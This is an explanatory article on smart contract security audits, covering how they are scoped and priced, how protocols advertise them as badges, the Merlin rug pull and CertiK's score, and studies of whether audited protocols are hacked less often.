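# Smart Contract Security Audits as Marketing Badges, and What They Suggest for AI Evaluation

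## What is a smart contract audit, and who pays for it?

A smart contract audit is a review of blockchain code for security flaws. The developers usually pay an outside firm to do it before they launch their service, and they often publish the firm's report to reassure customers. Thieves have still robbed many audited projects, including some with several audits. AI developers also choose the outside organizations that test their models, so the record of smart contract audits is relevant to AI evaluation.

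A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share, with no bank or broker in charge. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that moves assets automatically when its conditions are met. Nick Szabo, who set out the idea in 1994, compared it to a vending machine, which releases a snack once the buyer has paid and chosen one. A protocol is a financial service, such as an exchange or a lending platform, that developers build from one or more smart contracts, sometimes thousands. Together, these services make up decentralized finance, or DeFi. A protocol's size is usually measured by total value locked (TVL), the value of the assets its users have deposited. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) likens TVL to the total deposits at a bank.

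A flaw in such code is expensive because nobody can reverse a transfer once the contract has made it. Landsman and colleagues compiled a database of over 300 DeFi security breaches. The average loss exceeded $20 million, and users bore most of the losses and rarely got their assets back. Few of those users could have spotted the flaw themselves, because checking the code takes a programmer's training. They depend on somebody else to read it, preferably before launch, when fixing a flaw takes little more than the developers' time.

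### From quote to published report

An auditor cannot quote a sensible price until the client has decided on the scope, which is the exact version of the code to be reviewed and the questions the auditor agrees to examine. Developers normally identify the version by its commit hash, a string of characters unique to that state of the code. In *Expert Roundup*, Sawinyh (2019) asked three audit firms how they work. Hubert Ritzdorf of ChainSecurity told him that the firm settles the scope with the customer, and that the two may leave out some components for lack of time or money. Dan Guido of Trail of Bits compared the result to a car whose owner asks the mechanic to check only the alternator, so it may leave with a failing transmission.

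Many projects come to auditors without a scope. Arbitrum is a network that runs smart contracts on top of Ethereum, one of the main blockchains for them. Since August 2025, its foundation has subsidized audits for young projects. According to the first quarterly report on the foundation's *Arbitrum Audit Program*, 81 projects applied in three months and the selection committee turned down 57. Some of the rejected projects could not say which contracts they wanted reviewed, and others were still changing their code. The foundation introduces each successful applicant to four auditors, who compete for the job. On the forum of Scroll, another such network, the operators of an audit marketplace reported 22 quotes for three projects.

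The review usually starts with software. As *DAppSCAN* (2023) describes it, automated tools scan the code first, and then at least two experts go through it by hand. The tools quickly recognize known patterns of error but raise many false alarms. Fuzzing is a more demanding automated test that runs a contract on generated inputs to see whether anything breaks. The auditor can write rules that should always hold, such as that no user can withdraw more than their balance, and the software searches for a sequence of transactions that violates one. *Are We There Yet?* (2024) surveyed 16 auditors about their use of fuzzing tools and found that most valued ease of use, good documentation and the freedom to write such rules themselves. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through their own contacts. Eleven of the 16 worked alone, and their experience of reviewing smart contracts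 averaged 1.68 years.

Historically, auditors have made most of their findings by reading code manually. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019) covers 23 audits by Trail of Bits, nearly all of which combined manual reading with software, and manual reading was the main source of findings. Guido told Sawinyh that no automated analysis could find half of the bugs his firm discovers, even in theory. Both statements date from 2019, before the language models that now read code. The Arbitrum Foundation has kept the human audit but plans to add an AI-assisted review before it for every project it funds, running five tools in parallel so that it can compare them.

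Some auditors add formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code has a stated property. Sawinyh's experts disagreed about its worth. Daryl Hok of CertiK said that either the mathematical model finds an example of the vulnerability or the code is secure, though he limited this guarantee to vulnerabilities specified in advance. Guido called the term a buzzword and said his firm commonly finds serious flaws in formally verified code. Both can be right, because a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down.

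The auditor then grades each finding, typically on a scale from informational to critical, and sends the list to the developers with suggested repairs. The developers either fix each flaw or accept the risk. A careful auditor tests the repaired code, since a repair can fail or introduce a new flaw, and revises the report to record the outcome of each finding. Guido recommended that projects pay for this second review, which some auditors charge extra for.

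In the last step of an audit, the client decides whether to publish the report. The Arbitrum Foundation describes confidentiality between project and auditor as standard practice unless the project chooses to release the report. Arbitrum publishes its own in *Security audit reports*, a dated public list on which Trail of Bits has at least nine entries between July 10 and November 12, 2026. Each of those entries covers a named piece of code, such as a voting system or a bridge, so a team that keeps changing its code has to keep buying reviews.

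### What an audit costs and how long it takes

Prices run from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand, mostly according to the length and complexity of the code. Sherlock's *Smart Contract Audit Pricing*, a guide from a company that sells audits, gives these bands for 2026:

| Work | Price |
|---|---|
| Simple token | $5,000 to $20,000 |
| DeFi protocol of middling complexity | $40,000 to $100,000 |
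| Large system across several blockchains | Often above $150,000 |
| Each further review after fixes | $5,000 to $20,000 |
| Rush job | 20 to 40 percent extra |

A seller's guide is also an advertisement, so figures from a large buyer are a useful check. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Arbitrum Security Program*, a proposal from August 2026, reports 18 completed audits at an average of $50,706, well within Sherlock's middle band. The auditors read 71,366 lines of code, or about 4,000 per audit, and the foundation puts the cost at about $15 a line. Small audits cost far more per line. The third quarterly report on the Arbitrum Foundation's *Arbitrum Audit Program*, which covers the first 14 audits, gives an average of $45 a line overall and about $15 for codebases longer than 3,000 lines. An earlier Arbitrum subsidy proposal, on the governance site Goverland, used providers' fees to estimate an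 average of $200,000 for a two-month audit, but that was a planning figure for longer engagements and is a poor guide to the typical bill.

*Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing* (2025) puts the length of an audit at a few days for a simple contract and several weeks or months for a complex application. The 23 Trail of Bits audits took between one and twelve person-weeks, with a median of four, the equivalent of two people working for two weeks. Most had more than one author. Launching takes much longer than the review itself. Among Arbitrum's subsidized teams that had not yet launched, an average of about 135 days passed between signing the audit contract and going live. That delay matters to developers who have promised investors a launch date, and some of the projects that Arbitrum turned down had wanted an audit too soon for the committee to vet them and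 match them with an auditor.

### Who pays, and who relies on the result

The protocol pays for the audit from its own funds or its investors' money, and its developers use the findings to fix the code. The published report also goes, at no charge, to users deciding whether to deposit, investors deciding whether to buy in, and sometimes exchanges and insurers. Token prices tend to rise when a report comes out, so the client has a commercial reason to want a favorable one.

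Even when a third party pays most of the bill, the auditor still depends on the client whose code it reviews. Arbitrum's first-quarter subsidies covered 70 percent of the bill on average, but under the program's original proposal, on Goverland, the project still picks the auditor, subject to the committee's agreement. Projects were expected to choose based on weekly rate, availability and experience with similar work. The auditor is paid only after the project confirms that the work is complete and of good quality, and the foundation has also checked the report.

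Companies also pay for the audits of their own financial statements. What differs is nearly everything around the payment.

| | Financial audit of a public company | Smart contract audit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Securities law requires one | None |
| Timing | Every year | The client's choice, usually before a launch, a major update or a fundraising round |
| Who may do it | Licensed accountants | Anyone |
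| Standard | Common rules and a fixed form of opinion | Each firm's own method and format |
| Advice to the client | Rules restrict it | Common, and often part of the job |

The arrangement in the last row has a benefit and a drawback. An auditor who explains how to fix a vulnerability makes the code safer, and that is most of what a developer is paying for. But the same auditor then judges a repair it designed, and by the time the report appears, the worst findings may be labeled "resolved". Because the final report shows the code after repairs, readers have a harder time telling how many mistakes the team made at the start, and so how many more it may have made elsewhere.

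### What the published reports contain

Accounting researchers gathered 8,749 audit reports, covering 7,219 protocols and 99 audit firms, for the first large-sample study of these reports. Most came from De.Fi (formerly DeFiYield), which keeps the largest public archive of them. The researchers recorded by hand who did each audit, what the auditor tested and what it found. They also interviewed several of the leading firms. Their sample runs from 2017 to mid-2023, so it doesn't cover the AI tools or the prices of the past three years.

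The median report was 16 pages. The average report listed 6.7 issues, fewer than one of them major or critical, and clients had fixed about two-thirds of the major issues before the report came out. About half of the reports included direct recommendations to the client's developers. Seventy-one percent included a disclaimer of legal liability, and only 8 percent named an employee who had approved them. Most reports didn't state how long the audit took. Of those that did, about two-thirds were for audits that took a week or less, which is short compared with Trail of Bits' engagements. A typical example is Hacken's May 2021 audit of the Merlin protocol, a ten-page document with 26 items checked, four issues found and no guarantee.

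The archive is large, but it holds only reports that became public, and clients could withhold embarrassing ones. Its averages may therefore make the code look safer than it was. They also combine very different jobs. The 18 Arbitrum audits found 385 vulnerabilities, about 21 each, which is three times the archive's average. This gap need not mean that one group of developers was more careless, because Arbitrum's committee had vetted the auditors and the code averaged thousands of lines.

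Without a common standard, readers also struggle to compare reports. *Do We Agree on What an “Audit” Is?* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson, 2026) examined 160 reports from 26 firms that had each published at least 200. All of the reports described their findings in detail and 90 percent stated a scope, but only 26 percent defined their severity grades, so one firm's "low" could be another's "high". About 72 percent recorded whether the client had fixed each issue. Just one report (0.6 percent) met the study's test for identifying the code version. The true figure is probably higher, since the coders worked largely from section headings and could have missed a commit hash in the body of another section. Reports have become fuller over time. The share explaining the auditor's method rose from 40 percent in 2018 to 94 percent in 2025, though the share defining severity grades hardly rose.

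### The sellers

Anyone can enter this market. *DAppSCAN* counted 60 security teams recommended in August 2022 by Etherscan, a widely used website for looking up Ethereum transactions. Etherscan's directory had grown to 92 firms by the time Qasse and colleagues consulted it. Founders tend to come from computer science and engineering. Independent researchers also do audits. They have lower overheads and often charge less, but RareSkills' *smart contract audit* notes that their clients get one reviewer, while a firm can assign several. Other researchers are paid for each flaw they find, through bug bounties and audit contests.

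TechRate produced about a fifth of the audits in the accounting researchers' archive, more than any other firm, followed by InterFi with over a tenth. TechRate's prices started at $250 and InterFi charged $300 for a standard audit, while Trail of Bits and OpenZeppelin started at $5,000 and Hacken at $9,000. CertiK, with 6 percent of the audits, reported an average of twelve issues per audit, while TechRate's reports showed none. An empty list may mean that the code was short and copied from a sound template, or that the auditor missed problems, and the archive doesn't show which. Hok told Sawinyh in 2019 that when a project boasts of an audit without errors, an outsider can hardly tell whether the code is excellent or the auditor is bad.

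Firms seem to differ in what they look for. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) says that the leading auditors deliver comprehensive reports, while less experienced ones often check for surface patterns. In the archive, firms at the top of an outside ranking reported about nine more issues per audit than the rest. Some of that gap comes from how the ranking defines quality, since it partly rewards thorough reports.

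Landsman and colleagues define "top-tier" auditors by market share. Their list includes CertiK, PeckShield, Hacken, Halborn, Quantstamp and SlowMist, which dominate among the protocols they studied. Neither TechRate nor InterFi is on the list, probably because a count of all published reports gives a tiny token the same weight as a large lending platform. Projects with a subsidy and a vetted list of auditors also tend to choose the same firms. Of the 22 projects in an earlier Arbitrum scheme, nine chose Spearbit, and eight had never had an audit before.

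Established financial firms have started to buy auditors at the expensive end of the market. PwC's Swiss arm bought ChainSecurity in 2021 and sold it a year later. PYMNTS's *S&P Acquires OpenZeppelin to Bring Risk Assessment to On-Chain Finance* (2026) reported in September that S&P Global, the parent of the credit-rating agency, was acquiring one of the oldest specialists. OpenZeppelin has worked in the field since 2015, advertises over 900 security engagements and promises that at least two researchers inspect every line. The sale closed in October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenZeppelin Joins S&P Global as a Separate Business Unit* (2026), OpenZeppelin's founder, Demian Brener, still runs the firm and now reports to the president of S&P Global Ratings.

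## How are audits used to attract users?

Audit reports are technical, so protocols advertise them with badges. A badge is an auditor's logo, seal or score that a protocol shows users as a sign of safety. The simplest kind is a logo on the protocol's website, often linked to the report. Teams also announce finished audits on social media, usually around the launch, when the protocol has no track record yet. Leading audit firms told the accounting researchers that clients use the reports primarily to build trust with users and investors. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular client cared more about building trust or about fixing its code.

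CoinMarketCap, where people look up token prices, also displays an audit badge that only some auditors may supply. In its draft share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2025), CyberScope, a Greek firm that has audited thousands of projects, counts itself among the "select few". It also says that PinkSale, DxSale and similar sites, where new projects sell their tokens to the public, accept its reports. A badge can therefore help a project reach potential buyers, even if few of them open the report.

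CyberScope and CertiK also sell identity checks, called KYC after the banking term "know your customer". The firm verifies the team members' identities and issues a certificate, which the project can display beside its audit. This has some value because founders often use pseudonyms, and a thief whose name is known is easier to prosecute. But the certificate gives no information about the code, and it covers only the people who agreed to the check.

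Some audit firms also rate projects. CertiK's public leaderboard, Skynet, scores them out of 100, using inputs grouped under six headings: code security, fundamental health, operational resilience, community trust, market stability and governance strength. Only the first is directly about code. A project with a loyal following and a steady token price can therefore score better than its code alone would justify, and the headings don't show how many points a project loses for a serious vulnerability. A single score is also easy to repeat without the report behind it.

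### Does displaying an audit pay?

Token prices give the most direct measure of what a published report is worth to the client. The accounting researchers measured how each token's price moved around the day its audit report came out. Holders gained an average of 2.8 to 4.6 percent, depending on how many days the researchers counted, or 2.2 to 3.4 percent on an adjusted basis. Smart contract audits suit this kind of test because they are usually published on their own. A company's annual audit opinion comes out together with its profit figures, so nobody can be sure which of them moved the share price.

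A gain of this size is large compared with the price of an audit. For a token with a total value of $100 million, the smallest adjusted figure would mean an extra $2.2 million, over forty times the average bill in Arbitrum's program. Founders benefit only through the tokens they own, but they often own a lot of them.

The estimate is a poor guide to the tiny tokens that bought many of the cheapest audits, because price data existed only for the largest ventures, a small part of the archive. The client also chooses when to publish, and may release the report in the same week as a new feature or an exchange listing, which could also raise the price. Above all, a price rise shows that buyers welcomed the report, but it doesn't show whether the audit had made the code safer or buyers were just reacting to the auditor's logo.

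Buyers seem to have distinguished between reports. Prices rose more when an identifiable person signed the report, and when the auditor referred to industry guidelines. Buyers may have valued a signature because it puts the signer's reputation at risk. However, the highest-rated audit firms were about ten times as likely as the average firm to publish signed reports, so buyers may have been responding to the firm rather than the signature.

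Bhambhwani and Huang (2024) and Knechel, Maex and Park (2025) both found a similar pattern in deposits, with audits linked to higher total value locked. This could be because badges attract users, but it could also be because successful protocols buy more audits. A protocol that is growing quickly has more to protect and more money to spend on protecting it. The price study is less affected by this problem because it follows the same token over a few days.

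Users are more skeptical in interviews than these numbers suggest. Feng, Hitsch and colleagues interviewed DeFi users for *DeFi Auditing* (2023). The users considered audits necessary because they help people without technical training understand possible problems, improve the project's security, and show that the team is committed to security. Yet most thought audits did not work well enough. They complained that quality varied between firms, that no auditor could cover every vulnerability, and that auditors concentrated on technical faults and neglected the business logic, meaning what the code is supposed to achieve financially.

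Many of the complaints were about the reports themselves. Some users found them too technical to follow. Others couldn't find the information they wanted because the report was too abstract or the auditor had left the subject out. Interviews are weak evidence of how people behave with their money, but these answers are compatible with the price and deposit studies. A user can think that an audit proves little and still avoid projects without one, so a badge can help a project attract users even if hardly anyone trusts it much.

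### The Merlin case

Merlin was a new exchange on zkSync, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. (It was not the Merlin that Hacken audited in 2021.) Users earned rewards for depositing tokens in shared pools that other people traded against. The developers had copied their code from another exchange, Camelot, and given themselves administrator powers, according to The Block's *Crypto security firm vows refunds for victims of Merlin DEX scam* (2023). Those powers came with a private key, the secret that authorizes transactions, and whoever held it could take the users' deposits at any time.

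CertiK's audit of the Merlin protocol was dated April 14, 2023, and CertiK gave the project a security score of 90. According to DL News' *Merlin's $1.8m heist highlights role of code auditor CertiK*, the score then circulated as a sign that Merlin was safe to invest in, and promoters repeated it on Twitter. On April 26, insiders used their powers to take $1.82 million. The theft first looked like an outside attack, but CertiK and other analysts concluded that it was a rug pull, in which a protocol's own team steals users' deposits. CertiK cut the score to 38, but the promoters' posts still showed 90.

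The score fell 52 points after the insiders' theft, but the theft did not change the quality of the code, and the contract had always contained the powers they used. If those powers justified a low score on April 26, the score should already have been low on April 14. CertiK could reply that the theft revealed the team's intentions, which no reading of the code could have done. In that case, the earlier score of 90 rested partly on an assumption that the team was honest, and users could not tell that from the number.

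CertiK and its critics disagreed about whether it had warned users in its report. Hugh Brooks, CertiK's director of security operations, told DL News that the firm had raised concerns about centralized privileges and owner-only functions in a public report. The Block also reported that CertiK had warned in the audit about the developers' privileged access to deposits. Mikko Ohtamaa, who runs a trading protocol, replied that the report contained no warning of a master key. The money was stolen through a contract called MerlinSwapPair, and he said CertiK never mentioned in the audit that somebody could take all the money in that contract. He argued that an auditor who had seen this would have had to rate it critical or at least high severity.

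Both sides can be right about the text. Honest teams often keep special powers too, such as the ability to pause a contract during an attack, so even a sound project can receive a general warning about centralization. Merlin's depositors needed a much stronger warning, that the owners could empty the pool whenever they liked. Andy Zhou of BlockSec, another security firm, said he had never seen this withdrawal feature in an ordinary decentralized exchange. Zhou competes with CertiK, so his view calls for some caution, but his observation is specific and anyone who reads the code can check it.

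Zhou also attributed the weak warning to the usual assumption in audits that the client wants safe code and needs help finding mistakes. If the client is the thief, the auditor should be looking for deliberate backdoors instead. Ohtamaa had a harsher theory, that CertiK's work was automated and no human had read the code. Brooks denied this, saying the firm had around 150 human auditors and every audit included manual review.

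Brooks's broader defense was that an audit is "not a stamp of approval" and that users should read the report before they get involved. This is a fair description of an audit, but it is harder to reconcile with a score out of 100, which is meant to spare people the reading. The interviews by Feng and colleagues suggest that the advice would not have helped everyone, because some users who open the reports can't understand them.

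CertiK also announced that it was exploring a compensation plan for the victims, and told The Block that it had never before decided to pay compensation after a client cheated its investors. It offered the thieves a fifth of the money if they returned the rest. In a later, undated update, CertiK reported that it had frozen $160,000, about 9 percent of the total, with the help of partners. It said that two members of the client's team had taken part in an identity check, but two other core members had repeatedly refused to verify their identities. It also said that it had given its information to law enforcement in the United States and Britain.

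CertiK said the victims' fund had run into challenges. Lawyers and police had advised the firm to look for other ways to help, and it was still seeking a way to distribute the money it had committed. In the update, CertiK did not mention paying any victim. It promised to write clearer audit summaries and draw more attention to the risks of centralized powers, but maintained that it had identified the issue in its report.

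Merlin was not the first such case. In January 2022 the developers of Arbix Finance stole $10 million, three months after CertiK had marked all major and critical issues as resolved in its audit. CertiK said at the time that its audit had not covered the contract involved. That is a sound defense of the audit, but visitors to a project's website take an auditor's logo to cover the whole project, even if the auditor examined only some of its contracts.

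### What a bulk auditor told investors

The audit firm CyberScope submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in September 2025, seven months after TAC InfoSec, an Indian cybersecurity company, bought the firm. CyberScope claimed over 2,700 audits and more than 500 identity checks, for over 3,000 clients. If it did all of those audits since its founding, which it dates to 2023, it averaged at least 80 a month. That is a very different pace from Trail of Bits, whose audits took a median of four person-weeks.

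These totals are marketing figures and deserve some suspicion. In May 2026, eight months later, TAC InfoSec was still giving the number of audits as "over 2,700" in its press releases. The annual client counts are more useful. CyberScope had 736 clients at the end of 2023 and 558 at the end of 2024, a fall of 24 percent. The company said it had turned to established customers who pay more. It charges by the project and also earns money from partnerships, managing bug bounties and licensing its software.

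The finances of CyberScope's parent company give a rough idea of what CyberScope charges. In TAC InfoSec's *Transcript for Investor & Analyst Meeting* (2026), chief executive Trishneet Arora put the group's revenue at about $1,500 per customer, up from less than $1,000 a year earlier. That average covers every product the group sells, including security scans for ordinary companies, so a CyberScope audit may cost more or less. Still, the figure suggests a business that depends on many small sales, and it is far below the $50,706 average cost of an Arbitrum audit.

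CyberScope is franker in its prospectus's risk warnings than in its sales material. It warned that the public may blame it if a project with its badge turns out to be insecure or fraudulent, even if the firm is not at fault, and that it could lose business as a result. It also expected legal exposure from its disclaimers and from clients who misuse its work. The warning shows that the firm expects people to treat its badge as an endorsement despite its disclaimers. It is not evidence of how often these problems occur, because lawyers draft such lists to cover every possibility.

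CyberScope also warned that its revenue follows the crypto market, and the market has since delayed its share sale. The company originally planned to sell 1 million shares. Renaissance Capital's *CyberScope Web3 Security nearly quadruples shares offered* (2026) reported that in January 2026 it raised this to 3.8 million at $4 to $6 each. The sale would bring in $19 million and value the company at about $119 million. When an investor asked about the listing on June 30, Arora answered that the company had SEC approval but was waiting for a better market, and that the sale would take six weeks once it began. He added that smart contract audits were doing worse than the group's other businesses because crypto prices were down. Renaissance Capital's *CyberScope Web3 Security*, a profile of the offering stored in July 2026, listed no offering date or first trade.

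### Can a badge separate good projects from bad ones?

The usual economic defense of voluntary audits is that they work as signals. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that a degree can reveal a job applicant's ability even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find the degree easier to earn. Less able applicants would then decide a degree was not worth the effort, so employers could correctly infer that applicants who had one were more able.

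The same condition applies to badges. Call the value of a badge to a project *B*, and let the total cost of getting one, including repairs and delays, be *C*(good) for a good project and *C*(bad) for a bad one. The badge separates the two if

*C*(good) < *B* < *C*(bad).

If the benefit of a badge, *B*, is higher than its cost to good projects but lower than its cost to bad ones, only good projects buy it. If *B* is higher than both costs, every project buys a badge and it carries no information. If the two costs are equal, no value of *B* will separate the projects, however expensive the audit is, so a high price alone shows only that the team had money.

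Careless teams can face higher costs if the auditor is strict. Suppose a badge is worth $80,000 to any project of a certain size and a thorough audit costs $50,000. A careful team needs few repairs, while a careless one has to rewrite much of its code and pay for further reviews.

| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Audit fee | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Repairs and further reviews | $10,000 | $60,000 |
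| Total cost | $60,000 | $110,000 |
| Value of the badge | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Net result | $20,000 gain | $30,000 loss |

With these invented numbers, only the careful team buys an audit, so users can rely on the badge. Suppose another firm sells a report for $300, as InterFi did, and asks for no repairs. Both teams gain by buying that report, so a user who checks only whether a project is "audited" cannot tell which team is careful.

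An audit can still be a useful signal if users can tell strict auditors from lenient ones. A strict firm's logo would then be worth more, and careless teams would settle for a lenient firm's. The larger price reactions to signed reports suggest that some buyers of the biggest tokens make such distinctions. Buyers of small tokens probably do so less, since a listing site that accepts reports from several auditors gives them all a similar mark.

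Even a strict auditor's badge may fail to separate careful teams from careless ones, because an audit has no failing grade. Clients in the accounting researchers' archive had left about a third of the major issues unfixed when the report came out, and they could still call themselves audited. A careless team in the example above could skip most of the $60,000 in repairs, publish a report with open findings, and count on users not to read it. It could also keep its worst contract out of the audit's scope. Either option brings *C*(bad) closer to *C*(good).

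Cheap automated tools may have the same effect, with better consequences. TAC InfoSec (2026) announced in May that CyberScope would offer developers a free AI scanner. The headline promised free audits, but the announcement describes a tool for use before a formal audit, to clear up major risks and reduce repeated rounds of review. If it works, careless teams will gain the most, since they have the most to clean up. Their code will improve, so users could be safer overall, but the badge will become a weaker sign of which teams were careful in the first place.

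The argument is weakest for dishonest teams. Merlin's insiders did not need sloppy code to steal, only a working exchange and one reserved power, and an audit of such a project costs about as much as an audit of an honest one. The badge may even be worth more to a thief, who hopes to take all of the deposits, than to an honest team, which earns only fees on them. Merlin's insiders took $1.82 million, about 36 times the price of an average Arbitrum audit. An honest team also benefits from fixing the flaws an audit finds, because it plans to stay in business, but that benefit can easily be smaller than the proceeds of a theft.

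A badge could still deter thieves if it came with conditions that only thieves would find hard to meet. Giving an auditor a real name is a small risk for an honest developer and could put a thief in prison. But the identity check has to include everyone who can move the money, and two of Merlin's core members never identified themselves. A stricter condition would be to remove the owners' power to withdraw deposits. An honest exchange doesn't need that power, and without it a thief would have to find another way to steal. CertiK's report mentioned owner privileges, but CertiK gave Merlin a score of 90 with those privileges in place.

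## Are audited protocols hacked less often?

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) found that 105 of 218 hacked protocols, almost half, had a public audit before the hack. The figure can't show whether audits help, because it covers only protocols that were hacked.

A list of hacked protocols can't show whether audited protocols are hacked less often, because the hack rates also depend on how many protocols had audits. Suppose thieves robbed 40 of 1,000 protocols, and 20 of those 40 had audits. If 800 of the 1,000 had audits, the hack rate was 2.5 percent for audited protocols and 10 percent for unaudited ones. If only 200 had audits, the rates are reversed.

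Knowing how many audited protocols weren't hacked isn't enough either, because riskier protocols are more likely to buy audits. Because of this selection effect, comparing hack rates for audited and unaudited protocols partly measures how risky they were to begin with. The invented example below has 400 complex protocols and 600 simple ones, and an audit halves the risk of a hack for both kinds.

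| | Audited | Hacks | Rate | Unaudited | Hacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 300 | 24 | 8% | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| Simple | 100 | 1 | 1% | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| All | 400 | 25 | 6.3% | 600 | 26 | 4.3% |

There would have been 76 hacks here without audits, instead of 51, so audits prevent 25. Audited protocols still have the higher hack rate overall, because most of them are complex. They also make up 25 of the 51 victims, or 49 percent, which is close to Beyer's share. Audits that made no difference could produce a similar share if about half of all protocols bought one. Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, also warns against concluding from his count that audits don't reduce losses.

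### An early comparison that favored audits

In *SoK*, an overview of attacks on DeFi, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) did count the protocols that had not been hacked. They took 776 protocols on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain from DeFiLlama, a website that tracks DeFi deposits, and checked which had been audited. By the end of April 2022, attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited protocols (4.1 percent) and 33 of the 213 others (15.5 percent). The researchers concluded that an audit could cut the probability of an exploit by a factor of four.

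They called this a rough approximation because they had only 56 victims. Two bigger problems are that they didn't adjust for differences between the two groups and that their audit lists dated from June 20, 2022, seven weeks after the last attack they counted. The late date makes audits look more protective than they are, because a protocol that survived long enough to buy a late audit could count as audited all along, while one that collapsed after an early hack would probably never buy one.

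In a separate analysis of the victims alone, Zhou and colleagues tested whether two preventive defenses, an audit and a switch for pausing the protocol in an emergency, reduced the harm from an attack. They found no strong evidence that these defenses helped.

### The main study

Landsman and colleagues followed a much larger sample, 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025, and tried several ways of dealing with the selection effect. About 46 percent had an audit before launch, split almost evenly between top-tier and other auditors. About 4 percent, or between 160 and 200 protocols, were hacked within six months of launch. Six months is a reasonable window, since nearly 80 percent of the hacks they recorded happened in that time.

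The audited protocols were riskier because they gave thieves more to attack and more to steal. In a slightly larger set of 4,569 protocols, 25 percent of the audited ones used an oracle, a service that feeds outside data such as prices into a contract, compared with 12 percent of the unaudited ones. About 34 percent of the audited protocols ran on several blockchains, compared with 16 percent of the unaudited ones. The typical audited protocol also held roughly four times as much in deposits the day after launch as the typical unaudited one.

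The researchers started with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one trait while holding other recorded traits constant. In this regression, audited protocols had about 36 percent higher odds of a hack. This is weak evidence of any difference, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in slightly more than 5 percent of samples, and it is no evidence that audits cause hacks. The kind of protocol mattered far more, with lending platforms having about four times the odds of a hack, other things being equal.

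Next they paired each audited protocol with an unaudited one that seemed about as likely to buy an audit, judging by its size, technology and other recorded traits. This left 1,425 pairs. The two groups were now similar on those traits. For example, 17 percent of protocols in one group and 18 percent in the other used oracles. The difference in the odds of being hacked shrank to about 16 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

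This estimate isn't statistically significant, but it still limits how much audits could have helped. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 18 percent lower odds of a hack to 62 percent higher. If the pairs were comparable, audits did not halve the risk, let alone cut it to a quarter as in the 2022 comparison.

The pairs may not have been comparable, though. Matching can only account for recorded traits, and nobody recorded how difficult the code was or how good the programmers were. A team that knows its code is fragile has more reason to buy an audit, which would hide a real benefit, but a careful team may also be more likely to buy one, which would make audits look more effective than they are. Matching also excluded almost a third of the audited protocols, including about half of those that used an oracle, because they had no suitable partner. The result is therefore least informative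 about the complicated protocols that need an audit most.

### The FBI's advice as an experiment

Another way around selection is to find an event that led some teams to buy an audit for reasons unrelated to their risk. Economists call such an event an instrumental variable, or instrument. If teams exposed to the event later suffered fewer hacks than other teams, the audits are probably the reason, as long as the event didn't affect hacks in any other way.

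In August 2022 the FBI warned that criminals were increasingly exploiting DeFi protocols, and advised investors to check that a protocol had at least one independent code audit. Landsman and colleagues expected the warning to matter most for protocols run as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), in which the holders of a token vote on decisions. Those holders are investors themselves and can demand an audit. After the warning, the share of new protocols with an audit rose about 11 percentage points more among DAOs than among other protocols. But the researchers found no significant effect of those extra audits on hacks or losses.

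This test is much less informative than the matched comparison. Only 8 percent of the sample, or about 330 protocols, were DAOs. Even if all of them had launched after the warning, an increase of 11 points would mean only about 37 extra audits. At a hack rate of 4 percent, those 37 protocols would normally suffer one or two hacks in total. The test could therefore hardly have detected a benefit, and its standard error was four times the size of the estimate. The warning may also have led DAO members to demand other precautions, such as better protection of private keys, which would reduce hacks even if audits did not.

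### Do the largest auditors do better?

An average over all auditors combines firms that spend weeks on an audit with firms that sell a report for $300. Landsman and colleagues therefore tested top-tier auditors separately, defining them as the three with the largest market share in the six months before each launch. Auditors can gain market share through good work, but also through low prices or marketing. *The Role of Auditor Reputation in an Emerging Audit Marketplace* found that DeFi auditors can build a reputation partly through advertising.

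The results depend on the method.

| Test | Protocols | Hacks among top-tier clients | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without correction for selection | 3,721 | More | Yes |
| Correction for which protocols buy audits | 1,849 | Slightly more | No |
| Instrument based on ChatGPT's release | 1,627 | Fewer | Yes |
| Instrument based on blockchains used | 192 | Fewer | Yes |

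For the correction in the second row, the researchers estimated how likely each protocol was to buy any audit, then adjusted for that likelihood when comparing clients of top-tier auditors with other audited protocols. They found no effect. However, the adjustment doesn't account for which kind of auditor a protocol chose. If the riskiest teams prefer a famous firm, that bias remains and could hide a benefit.

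For the ChatGPT test, the researchers reasoned that after the chatbot's release in November 2022, teams with their own programmers could check more code themselves and would see less point in paying for an expensive auditor. They counted a team as having programmers if it had a public GitHub repository before launch. These teams became 17 percentage points less likely to hire a top-tier auditor, relative to other teams. If top-tier audits prevent hacks, these teams should also have been hacked more often relative to the others, and the estimates imply that they were.

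Landsman and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's release affected hacks only through the choice of auditor, but it could have affected them in other ways. Teams may have published careless code written by ChatGPT, and thieves may have used it to search public repositories for flaws. Either would have raised the number of hacks among GitHub teams just as those teams stopped hiring top-tier auditors, so the test would overstate how much those auditors prevent hacks. The test could also understate their effect, because teams that caught their own bugs with ChatGPT would have had fewer hacks. Landsman and colleagues also found that code contributions to DeFi projects dropped on days when ChatGPT was out of service for over three hours. If developers relied on it that much, it probably changed the quality of their code.

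Two of the supporting checks also have problems. One was supposed to confirm that GitHub teams and other teams had followed similar trends in the 12 months before ChatGPT's release, but it covers May 2022 to April 2023, which includes five months after the release. The other repeated the test on 370 protocols launched close to the release and produced a larger effect, but three of its supporting figures match those for the 1,627 protocols to the last decimal. That is very unlikely with different samples and looks like a copying error.

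There were also few relevant cases. About 7 percent of the full sample had a public repository. At that rate, about 114 of the 1,627 protocols would have one, and a drop of 17 points would mean at most 19 fewer top-tier audits. Among 19 protocols, fewer than one would normally be hacked.

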